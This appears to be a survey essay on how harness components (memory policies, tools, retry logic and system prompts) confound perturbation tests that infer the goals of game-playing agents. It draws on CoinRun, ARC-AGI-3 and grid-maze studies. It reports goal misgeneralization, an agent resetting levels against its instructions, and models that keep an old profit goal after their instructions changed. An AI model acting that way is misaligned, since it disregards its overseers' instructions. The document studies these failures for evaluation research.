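# How memory, tools, retries and prompts change the results of perturbation tests on language-model game agents

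## Perturbation tests and the software around a game-playing model

A perturbation test changes a familiar environment in a controlled way and compares an agent's behaviour before and after. In a game the change is usually small, such as moving an object, freezing an enemy or altering one rule. Researchers use these tests for goal attribution, which means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The method developed in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to play by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers now also put large language models into games. A language model takes in text or images and returns text, so other software has to show it the game, keep track of its past moves and carry out its actions. This software is called the harness, or scaffold, and the same model can play very differently in two different harnesses.

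### Reading a goal from a small change

Good play in a familiar game is weak evidence about an agent's goal, because many goals would produce the same play. Experimenters therefore look for a change to the game that would make the candidate goals produce different play. An early example is *Toybox* (2019), a suite of Atari-style games that experimenters can edit. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, trained agents appear to dig a tunnel through the wall on purpose. The proposed test gives the agent a board with a tunnel complete except for one brick and checks whether the agent aims at that brick.

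Later work often returns to CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level, the coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle on the way is fatal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of this kind for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way. Going right and getting the coin had led to the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right.

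There are two quite different ways to do badly on a changed level. A capability failure is a failure to find or carry out a way to the goal: the character dies or gets stuck. A goal failure is the competent pursuit of something other than the intended goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. They also gave the distinction a formal version. Let $\tau$ be the record of one run. One explanation of $\tau$ is that an agent was pursuing some reward function $R$; the other is that a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions, produced it without any goal. Averaging over the possibilities on each side gives

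$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

where each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight that a hypothesis carries before anyone looks at the run. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the changed environment is low and yet $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world the calculation worked as intended. Runs that headed efficiently for the goal's old location came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and runs that wandered at random away from a memorized path with probability 0.07. Langosco and colleagues concede that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. For CoinRun itself they relied on watching what the agents did.

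Moving the coin showed that the agents were not after the coin. It did not show what they were after, since "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" still predicted the same behaviour. So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through it 114 times, which favours "go right". (The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, disagreed with the agent's own behaviour and gave its highest values just before the wall.)

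Raw success rates would have hidden much of this. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The trained agent was mostly collecting coins that happened to lie in its path.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already seen a large improvement when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why rare cases matter so much. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so if the levels that separate the two goals are rarer than the margin of error that training tolerates, some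 policy meets the training standard and still pursues the wrong goal afterwards. Their theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers some support for describing these small networks as having goals. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach particular coloured shapes, then offered them pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fit, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, even though nothing in the training required such consistent choices.

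Not every failed perturbation test reveals an agent's goal, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that play the Atari tennis game Pong by tracking the opponent's paddle, which normally moves with the ball. They play worse when the opponent stands still. To rule out difficulty as the cause of such drops, Blüml and colleagues chose mostly changes that make a game easier, and checked 15 of them on human players. They call the resulting policies misaligned. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, though, the Pong result looks more like a capability failure, because the agent has lost its means of locating the ball and nothing suggests that it is now pursuing something other than points.

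### What surrounded the Atari and CoinRun agents

Reinforcement-learning researchers learned fairly early that the software around their agents could also distort results. The best-documented case is the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviewed how the field was using it. Most agents played with frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for several frames, usually four or five. Many also used frame stacking, which joins the latest frames into one input so that the agent can tell which way things are moving. Some experimenters ended a training episode when the player lost a life, others only when the game was over. Researchers often compared scores without accounting for these differences.

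Machado and colleagues worried most about determinism. An Atari game starts in the same state every time, and the same button presses always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of presses without responding to the screen. To show the problem, they tested the Brute, an algorithm that does roughly this. Their remedy was "sticky actions", in which the emulator has a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a standard neural-network agent that chooses its moves from the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123. Across 60 games, DQN and a second learning method performed worse in only three.

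Sticky actions are a kind of perturbation test, and their effect depended almost entirely on the kind of agent. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction effect. Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as part of a standard protocol, along with ending episodes only at game over and counting skipped frames as training data. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues still used the same settings, a frame skip of four and a repeat probability of 0.25.

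The CoinRun agents had much less software around them. Langosco and colleagues used a suite of games from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019). The suite gives the agent a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and 15 possible actions, and the games respond without randomness. Langosco and colleagues stacked no frames and left out the recurrent layer that would have carried information from one step to the next, so each action depended on a single image. An agent that had run past the coin had no record of it, no map and no written instructions. Little besides the trained network could explain why it kept going right.

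### One turn of a language-model agent

A language model that plays a game has a great deal of software around it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define the harness as the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment. It excludes the model's weights, its training data and the game itself. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats the agent as the model and the harness together. One turn of a game such as Pokémon, in which the player explores a map, collects creatures and fights battles with them, shows how this works in practice.

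At the start of each turn, the harness converts the game's state into text or images, and the model receives only what this conversion includes. The agent in Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) received selected contents of the Game Boy's memory and a screenshot. *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025) used structured text that listed each active creature's type, remaining health and available moves, with the damage and accuracy of each move. Other harnesses annotate the screen image. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), for example, draws grid lines and coordinate labels over it because models misread positions.

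Next the harness assembles a prompt, the full text sent to the model for this turn. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes Pokémon Red, a standing system prompt sets out the rules, the controls, the available tools and the overall goals of becoming Champion and completing the Pokédex (the game's catalogue of creatures). The harness then adds recent actions and their outcomes, the current state, any critique of earlier play, the current sub-task and relevant entries from a memory store. It has to select what to include because a model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in for one reply. The *General Modular Harness* keeps the past N states and actions, where N is chosen by hand.

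The model replies in text, and the harness extracts a move from the reply. The Pokémon battle agents had to answer in a fixed format so the program could check a move before applying it. A reply may instead call a tool. The agent in *Gemini 2.5* had a pathfinder and a tool for boulder puzzles, both of which were copies of Gemini with more specialized prompts. Once the harness has a legal move, it translates the move into button presses, logs the result and starts the next turn.

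The harness also determines what happens when something goes wrong. It may ask the model again after an unusable reply, or restart the level after a loss. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a restart rule for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. When an attempt at a level ends in "game over", the controlling program ordinarily resets the level. The experimenters had told the model not to reset levels itself, but it sometimes did.

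ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much of this the experimenter chooses. The games fix a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a small set of actions, and the player is not told the objective (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The benchmark counts moves in the game but does not count tool calls, reasoning steps and retries inside the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lists what remains open: whether the model gets an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of changes since the last move; what it remembers; which tools it has; whether it returns one action or a sequence; and how often the harness calls it.

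These choices have large effects on success, which is not the same as evidence about goals. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) lets experimenters switch perception, memory and reasoning modules on or off. Without this harness, 40% of runs failed to beat random play (excluding text-only models). On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, one model averaged 13.3% by itself and 85.1% inside the harness of *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much help is fair, and *VideoGameBench* (2025) deliberately provides little.

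### A checklist of eight components

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components. They include a component only if it recurs across systems, corresponds to a separate mechanism or point of failure, and could plausibly change what the agent can do, how safe or auditable it is, or what it costs. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they call the extension to other tasks a hypothesis. The division seems to fit games fairly well. Their running example is an agent that does research on the web; the last column here uses a game instead.

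| Component | What it controls | In a game agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides the task, orders its actions and stops | One model call per move, or a plan for twenty moves |
| Context and memory | What information reaches the model and what carries over between turns | Recent screens, a running summary, a file of notes |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how replies become actions | Button presses, a pathfinder, a way to run code |
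| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | A system prompt with the goal, the rules and some tips |
| Sandboxing | Limits on files, network and processes | Whether the agent's code can open the game's own files |
| Permission model | What the agent may do freely, with approval or never | Whether the model may reset a level |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and records for diagnosis | Tests for illegal moves, logs of prompts and replies |
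| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and timeouts | Saved games, repeated attempts, a time limit |

Gertler and colleagues explain why they kept some neighbouring rows separate even though they look as if they could be combined. For instance, operational knowledge and context both supply information to the model, but either can fail while the other is sound. An agent may have correct instructions but outdated information about its surroundings, or it may know its surroundings accurately and have no idea how to proceed.

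Four parts of the harness matter most for perturbation tests: memory, map and planning tools, retry logic, and the system prompt. Suppose a language model plays CoinRun and an experimenter moves the coin. The model might run past it because it noted in earlier levels that the coin is always at the right-hand end. A pathfinder that always plots a route to the far wall would produce the same result, whatever the model's goal. So would a system prompt with the instruction to finish the level, because the model would be following that instruction when it ran past the coin. Retry logic affects the number of successes, since a harness that restarts the level after every death gives the model several chances to come across the coin, instead of the one it gets if the harness stops at the first death.

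## How the harness enters the inference from behaviour to goals

A perturbation test compares an agent with itself, in the same harness before and after the change, so one might expect the harness to cancel out. Sometimes it does. Let $B(M,H,E)$ be some measured behaviour of model $M$ in harness $H$ and environment $E$, such as the fraction of runs in which the agent heads for a key, and let $E'$ be the changed environment. The perturbation effect is

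$$D(M,H)=B(M,H,E)-B(M,H,E').$$

The subtraction removes whatever the harness adds equally to both terms. If a clumsy interface lowers $B$ by 0.1 in both versions of the game, $D$ stays the same. But many features of a harness matter in only one version. For example, a stored note that the coin is always at the right-hand end does harm only in the version where the coin has been moved.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe one turn of an agent formally. Let $s_t$ be the state of the whole episode, including the history, files and plan as well as the game. The harness turns this state into a context, $c_t=C_H(s_t)$, and the model draws its action from a distribution $\pi_M(\cdot\mid c_t)$. The model's choice therefore depends only on $c_t$, and the harness determines what $c_t$ contains. For this reason Wang and colleagues, too, count the model and the harness together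 as the agent. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that if a redesigned interface changes what a model can do, its benchmark score can't be credited to the model's weights alone.

### Why the difference does not identify a goal

Even a perfectly measured $D$, over any number of changes to the game, does not determine the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that an agent's behaviour alone does not determine what it wants. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which is what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour with whatever skill or bias the agent has. The observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$, which lists what the agent does in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner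 produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$.

A preference for simple explanations does not rescue the inference. An agent that wants $R$ and plans well has a twin that wants exactly the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible. The twin behaves identically, and its description is barely longer. In terms of probability,

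$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and the left-hand side has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, a set of assumptions about how the agent plans.

In a maze experiment, the practical difficulty comes from ordinary planners rather than perverse twins, and in a language-model agent the harness is part of the planner. A pathfinder, a short memory and a step limit all affect how the model's goals translate into the agent's behaviour. Unlike a psychologist, the experimenter can read this part of the planner, because the harness is a program, so that part of $P(p)$ need not be a guess.

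*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for agents that behave optimally. An experimenter who can choose the environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from observing such an agent in too few of them, and sometimes a handful of environments is enough. Some ambiguity always remains, since doubling every reward changes no choice, but it matters little. A language-model agent does not behave optimally, and one that has lost half its instructions may look either incompetent or optimal for a different goal.

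To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an observer also needs to know its beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two lets an observer make a fair guess at the third. An observer can usually guess that an animal is acting from hunger or fear, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer knows neither the desires nor the beliefs, and the beliefs change with the prompt. When a system prompt identified Google's Gemini as Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the identity. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, and that Gemini was not just pretending.

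Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict what it will do after a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical medical AI that picks one of two treatments and correctly knows how both work in its usual patients. It must then choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two different internal models fit everything observed so far, so the AI's past choices cannot show which one it has. Under one model, the first treatment now succeeds in 20% of cases and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. In a perturbation test, the experimenter has the reverse problem of inferring the goal from the choice in the changed environment, and needs to know the agent's beliefs to do so.

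*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together. Each time step contributes the factors

$$P(a_t\mid b_{t-1},g)\;P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)\;P(b_t\mid s_t).$$

The action depends on the goal $g$ and the current belief $b$, the action changes the state $s$, and the new state leads to a new belief. In a language-model agent, the harness strongly affects that last factor, the belief update. The formula becomes much simpler if belief always equals the true state, which an experimenter can try to achieve by showing the model the full state.

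### Three routes to a wrong conclusion

A harness can mislead the observer by withholding information that the agent needs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define what an agent observes as the variables that feed directly into its decision. All other variables are latent, and the agent can at best infer them. A harness makes information latent when it drops old messages or leaves an object out of its description of the screen.

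An agent that was never told about a rule change may keep playing expertly under the old rule rather than act at random. To an observer, this can look like a goal failure, even though the cause is missing information about the game.

When the harness supplies part of the solution, a perturbation test tends to err in the opposite direction, by crediting the model with the harness's adaptability. Suppose an experimenter puts a wall across the agent's path and the agent walks round it. If a pathfinder worked out the new route, the model may simply have repeated its last call, even though the agent seems to be pursuing the exit flexibly. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares matched runs to separate the steps that a model starts by itself, those that a prompt tells it to take and those that the surrounding system performs. A perturbation test needs to separate them too.

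The harness may also supply the goal. If the system prompt includes an instruction to reach the exit, and the agent does so after every change, the test shows that the model follows the instruction robustly but gives no evidence that it would try to reach exits without the prompt.

Old context can also supply a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions and ran them for 10 more steps with the earlier history still in context. Throughout, the simulation put pressure on the agents to abandon whichever goal was active. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. It is unclear whether they missed the edit or gave more weight to their own earlier actions. Someone who saw only the new prompt and the last 10 steps could easily conclude that these models have a persistent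 preference for profit.

### A door, a key and a lever

In an invented example, an agent plays a familiar game in which a key opens the door to the exit. The experimenter changes the rule so that a lever opens the door instead, and the game announces this once, at the start. The key is still there, and later the agent goes for it. This raises the question of whether the agent's goal is the key or the exit.

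If it wants the key, it seeks the key with probability 0.9 in either of two harnesses. If it wants the exit, everything depends on what it can still read. One harness uses rolling truncation, which drops the oldest turns when the context window fills, and the announcement has gone. An agent that wants the exit then seeks the key with probability 0.85, because as far as it can tell the key still opens the door. The other harness keeps the announcement in view, and the probability is 0.1. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours "wants the key" over "wants the exit", is

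$$\frac{0.9}{0.85}\approx 1.06\ \text{ with truncation,}\qquad \frac{0.9}{0.1}=9\ \text{ without.}$$

An observer who starts from even odds and sees the agent seek the key ends up 51% confident that it wants the key if the harness truncates the announcement, and 90% confident if the announcement stays in view. Repeating the test is a poor remedy because, if the runs are independent, it takes about 38 key-seeking runs with truncation to provide as much evidence as one without it. Leaving the key alone is also weak evidence after truncation. It favours "wants the exit" by 1.5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 when the announcement is in view.

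$D$ shows the same effect. If both kinds of agent sought the key 95% of the time under the old rule, an agent that wants the key has a $D$ of 0.05 in both harnesses. An agent that wants the exit has a $D$ of 0.85 if the harness keeps the announcement and 0.10 if truncation removes it, so with truncation the experimenter has to distinguish 0.10 from 0.05.

An observer who does not know the memory settings falls between these two cases. If truncation has a 50% chance of happening, an agent that wants the exit seeks the key with probability 0.475, and the ratio is about 1.9. The easiest improvement is to save the exact text the model received on the turn when it set off for the key, and check whether the announcement was in it.

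### A grid world with everything in view

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by leaving the agent almost nothing to remember. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn as text. On every turn, the model saw the whole grid, including the goal and its own position, and chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open rooms to mazes without loops. They generated 300 grids and ran the agent ten times on each, limiting each run to 1.5 times the length of the shortest path.

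The harness was very simple, with a prompt that contained the instructions and the current grid but no record of earlier moves. *Introducing Project Telos*, the team's first post on the project, calls the agent in its early experiments "memoryless".

Arghal and colleagues give several reasons for showing the model the whole grid. Doing so leaves no hidden facts that the agent might have false beliefs about, lets a standard search algorithm compute the best moves, and removes memory and exploration as confounds. They also had a practical reason, since language models played badly when they could see only part of the grid.

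In those attempts, described in an appendix, fog covered the grid, and a square became permanently visible once the agent came within three squares of it with no wall in the way. The model received its past states and actions as well as the full conversation. It still backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort did not help, and neither did giving the model its own earlier reasoning, which dealt almost entirely with the next step from the current square. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, had the same problems, except that nobody saw it try to walk into a wall.

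These are informal observations without success rates, and newer models may well do better. But they complicate the lever example, where the 0.1 assumed that an agent uses an announcement it can still read, because in the fog the model made little use of information that was in its context. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a similar task for nine models with a much shorter memory, just the current map and the previous one. Running one model with both memory arrangements would show whether the longer history helps.

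When the agent could see the whole grid, it played well, though less well as difficulty increased. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure, with p-values for success and accuracy between 0.179 and 0.949. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to the task rather than to incidental features of a layout.

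That conclusion is probably right, but the test was easy to pass. According to *Introducing Project Telos*, the test is partly meant to catch an agent that keeps walking to the square where the goal used to be. The CoinRun agents had learned roughly this habit in training. GPT-OSS-20B had no earlier grid in its context, so it had no old location to return to. The test could still have exposed a preference for one direction, but perhaps not reliably. If the original starts and goals were random, an agent that preferred moving right would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and these differences would largely offset each other in the average.

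### Reading the model's map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers each of its layers produces as it computes a reply. Activations can carry information that never appears in the reply, and researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read it out. These probes took the activations from just before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding beyond the edge. A linear probe was right about 39% of the time, and a small neural network about 70%. The decoded maps identified between 83% and 99% of goal squares but also labelled neighbouring squares as goals.

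With such a map, we can check whether a wrong move was reasonable given what the model took the grid to be. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate maps and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is the right kind of evidence because it includes information about the model's beliefs, which can't be determined from behaviour alone.

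This evidence is weaker than it looks. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves were correct on the true grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded grid. On 7×7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded grid were correct on the true one. Some genuine mistakes must therefore match an imprecise decoded grid by chance. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

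After the model had reasoned, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. A different probe was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the map's layout towards representing the immediate choice.

To find out whether the model uses this information, they took activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different position and copied them into the original run. Replacing a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing all layers changed it every time, but that is almost the same as showing the model the other grid or giving it the other answer. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, obtained clearer causal results on relational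 reasoning tasks. They altered a sparse set of internal entries that link entities to their relations, which gave the models "false memories" and changed their behaviour predictably.

Even a perfect map would not establish the model's goal. The prompt identified one square as the goal, so finding that square with a probe shows only that the model encoded this information from the prompt.

### The useless key

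In a few grids, the agent sometimes picked up a key it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In grids with a key but no door, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a layout with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate there was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

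The 75% is a share of the non-optimal moves, which were only about 3 in 100 in the grids without a door, so detours towards the key made up roughly 2 moves in 100. In open space, two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to any given object, so a fair number of mistakes would take it towards the key by chance. The two-route layout is stronger evidence, because an indifferent agent might be expected to split its runs about evenly. But Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the agent took the same route when no key lay on it.

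They tentatively suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always suppress this association. But the prompt also contained a lot about keys. It had a legend entry about keys unlocking doors, the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door" in a passage on mechanics, a sample grid with a key in it, and a status line on every turn showing whether the agent was carrying the key. The published prompt is a single template for all the key experiments, so this material was apparently there even when the grid had no door. The prompt did make fetching the key conditional on a door blocking the path. Still, a player who had just read all this might pick up a key on the way without valuing it.

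A few changes to the prompt would help to decide between these explanations. The experimenter could delete the passage on keys and doors, state that the key does nothing, or keep the object but call it a stone. If the agent stopped pursuing the key once the passage was gone, the harness had been supplying the goal. If it still collected keys that no instruction mentioned, but ignored the same object when it was called a stone, the explanation from training would look much stronger. The experimenter could also vary the reasoning effort. The researchers set it to "low" because the model otherwise failed to finish its reasoning on large, dense grids, but with more reasoning it might have noticed that there was nothing to unlock.

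Memory could have changed the result in either direction. The agent chose each move with no record of its earlier reasoning, so after a step towards the key it could turn back on the next turn. If it had seen that reasoning, it might have completed more of these detours, or it might have settled on the goal at the outset and stuck to it. *Introducing Project Telos* shows a related problem in a plain maze, where the model's preferred moves on two neighbouring squares pointed at each other. An agent that followed them would move back and forth between the two squares forever, and without a memory it could not notice the loop. A list of its last few moves might be enough to get it out, though the runs in the fog give some reason to doubt this.

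## What the agent remembers

GPT-OSS-20B chose each move in those mazes with no record of the moves before it. Most game harnesses do keep a record, because a language model retains nothing between calls. The harness must resend any information the model needs about the game so far with every request. An agent's memory is therefore largely a rule about which old text to resend, and in what form.

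Suppose again that a game announces on turn 1 that a lever now opens the door, and the agent reaches the door on turn 200. What information the agent still has about the lever depends on this rule.

### From turn 1 to turn 200

Under full history, the harness sends all 199 earlier turns along with the current screen, so the announcement is still there word for word. But the full history may not fit in the context window. A screen in ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a grid of 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, 200 screens come to about 820,000 characters.

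The plainer of ARC-AGI-3's two official harnesses uses rolling truncation with a limit of 175,000 characters (Lencevicius, *When the Harness Decides Success*, 2026). About 42 screens fit within that limit, so turn 1 disappears at around turn 43, and on turn 200 the model sees nothing from before about turn 159. It can't tell from the remaining text what the lost turns contained.

Notes that the model writes for itself only partly solve this problem. The system prompt invites the model to repeat, in its visible reply, anything worth keeping. But each reply drops out with its turn, so a note lasts only if the model copies it into a new reply before then. With room for 42 screens, the model must copy a note about the lever at least four times to keep it from turn 1 to turn 200. If it fails to copy the note in time even once, the note is lost.

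With compaction, the harness waits until the history reaches the limit, asks the model to summarize it, and replaces the old turns with the summary. The next summary covers the previous one plus the turns since. Compaction can happen very often, since a single move may return an animation of several screens. In four ARC-AGI-3 games that Lencevicius ran with compaction, the model wrote a new summary about every six moves. At that rate, roughly 30 successive summaries have to mention the lever for it to still be in the history at turn 200.

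Retained reasoning affects what each turn contains, and a harness can combine it with any of these policies. Current models usually reason privately before they reply. If the harness sends back only the replies, the model's context on turn 200 shows that it went left on turn 199, but not why. With retained reasoning, the harness sends back the private reasoning too. This takes up space, so the harness still has to truncate or summarize eventually.

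### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

Much of the evidence on these policies comes from ARC-AGI-3, which is unusually demanding of memory. The player has to work out the rules and the objective by acting. Each game has at least six levels. Random play occasionally solves the first, but later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. The player may need a rule from level 2 to solve level 5, even though the screen doesn't show it.

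The designers also excluded letters, numbers and recognizable objects such as keys. This gives a model fewer chances to act on associations like the one that may have drawn GPT-OSS-20B to its useless key.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the agent's number of actions with a human's. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the baseline $h$ is the action count of roughly the median person among those who finished it. If the agent needs $a$ actions, *ARC-AGI-3* defines its score on level $l$ as

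$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. (In practice the harness stops a run at five times the human count.) Level $l$ has weight $l$, so an agent that clears the first $k$ of $n$ levels scores

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

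on the game. The first term caps the score by the levels cleared. In a game of six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that fails only the last level can get at most 15/21, or 71.4%.

This measures success and speed but doesn't distinguish capability failures from goal failures. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on its semi-private games, which ARC Prize withholds from the public and uses to compare models.

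### Facts the agent can look up and facts it cannot

An agent that loses old turns may recover what it needs by looking again. Lencevicius tested when this works, using artificial episodes from a generator called PersistGym-lite. Early in an episode, the agent sees a fact or clues from which it can derive one. After some routine steps, it must choose the fact from ten options, so a guess is right 10% of the time. In some versions the agent can take a lookup action, which uses a step and shows the fact again, while in others the fact never reappears.

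The main experiment compared full history with a truncated window of 24,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), in episodes long enough for the window to have dropped the fact. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model from OpenAI, played 200 episodes under each condition. Lencevicius later repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 200 for facts the agent had seen directly.

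| Memory and task | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no lookup available | 200 | 200 |
| Full history, lookup available | 200 | 198 |
| Truncated window, no lookup available | 15 | 0 |
| Truncated window, lookup available | 200 | 200 |

For GPT-6 Luna, truncation lowered success from 100% to 7.5% when the fact could not be seen again and made no difference when it could. Let $F$ be the success rate with full history and $W$ the rate with the truncated window. The interaction effect, in percentage points, is

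$$(F_{\text{no lookup}}-W_{\text{no lookup}})-(F_{\text{lookup}}-W_{\text{lookup}})=(100-7.5)-(100-100)=92.5,$$

with a 90% confidence interval from 89.5 to 95.5.

Lencevicius designed the episodes so that the truncated window would lose the fact, and treats the drop to chance as a check that it did. The more interesting result is that GPT-6 Luna recovered the fact whenever it could. It made 201 lookups in 200 episodes with the truncated window and none with full history. The controls make other explanations unlikely. When the harness repeated the fact at the moment of choice, the model was right every time. Spreading an episode over many turns did not measurably reduce accuracy, since the model answered 399 of 400 questions correctly in conversation and all 400 when the same material came in a single prompt.

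Truncation also made an episode cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as with full history, even though it reduced the number of tokens by 10% to 16%. Providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, and dropping the oldest turn changes the opening every time. Whether truncation raises the cost therefore depends on the provider's prices.

Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, but it did not guess after truncation had removed the fact. It chose none of the ten options in any of its 400 long episodes without a lookup (200 with a fact it had seen and 200 with a fact it had to derive). GPT-6 Luna chose an option in 387 of its 400 and was right in 31, about what guessing would produce. Haiku's interaction effect was 101 points. Most of the difference from Luna's effect comes from Haiku not guessing, and the rest comes from two refusals under full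 history, which happened because some episodes were set in a fictional biology laboratory, so the larger effect does not mean that Haiku lost more memory.

The note-taking instruction, a single sentence in the system prompt beginning "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply", raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate in the hardest condition only from 7.5% to 28.5%. The agent's notes contained the fact it needed in 21.5% of episodes, and it used the fact in all of them. Guessing correctly about 10% of the time in the remaining episodes would account for nearly all the other successes. The main difficulty was therefore deciding what to write down, which is hard for an agent that does not yet know what it will need.

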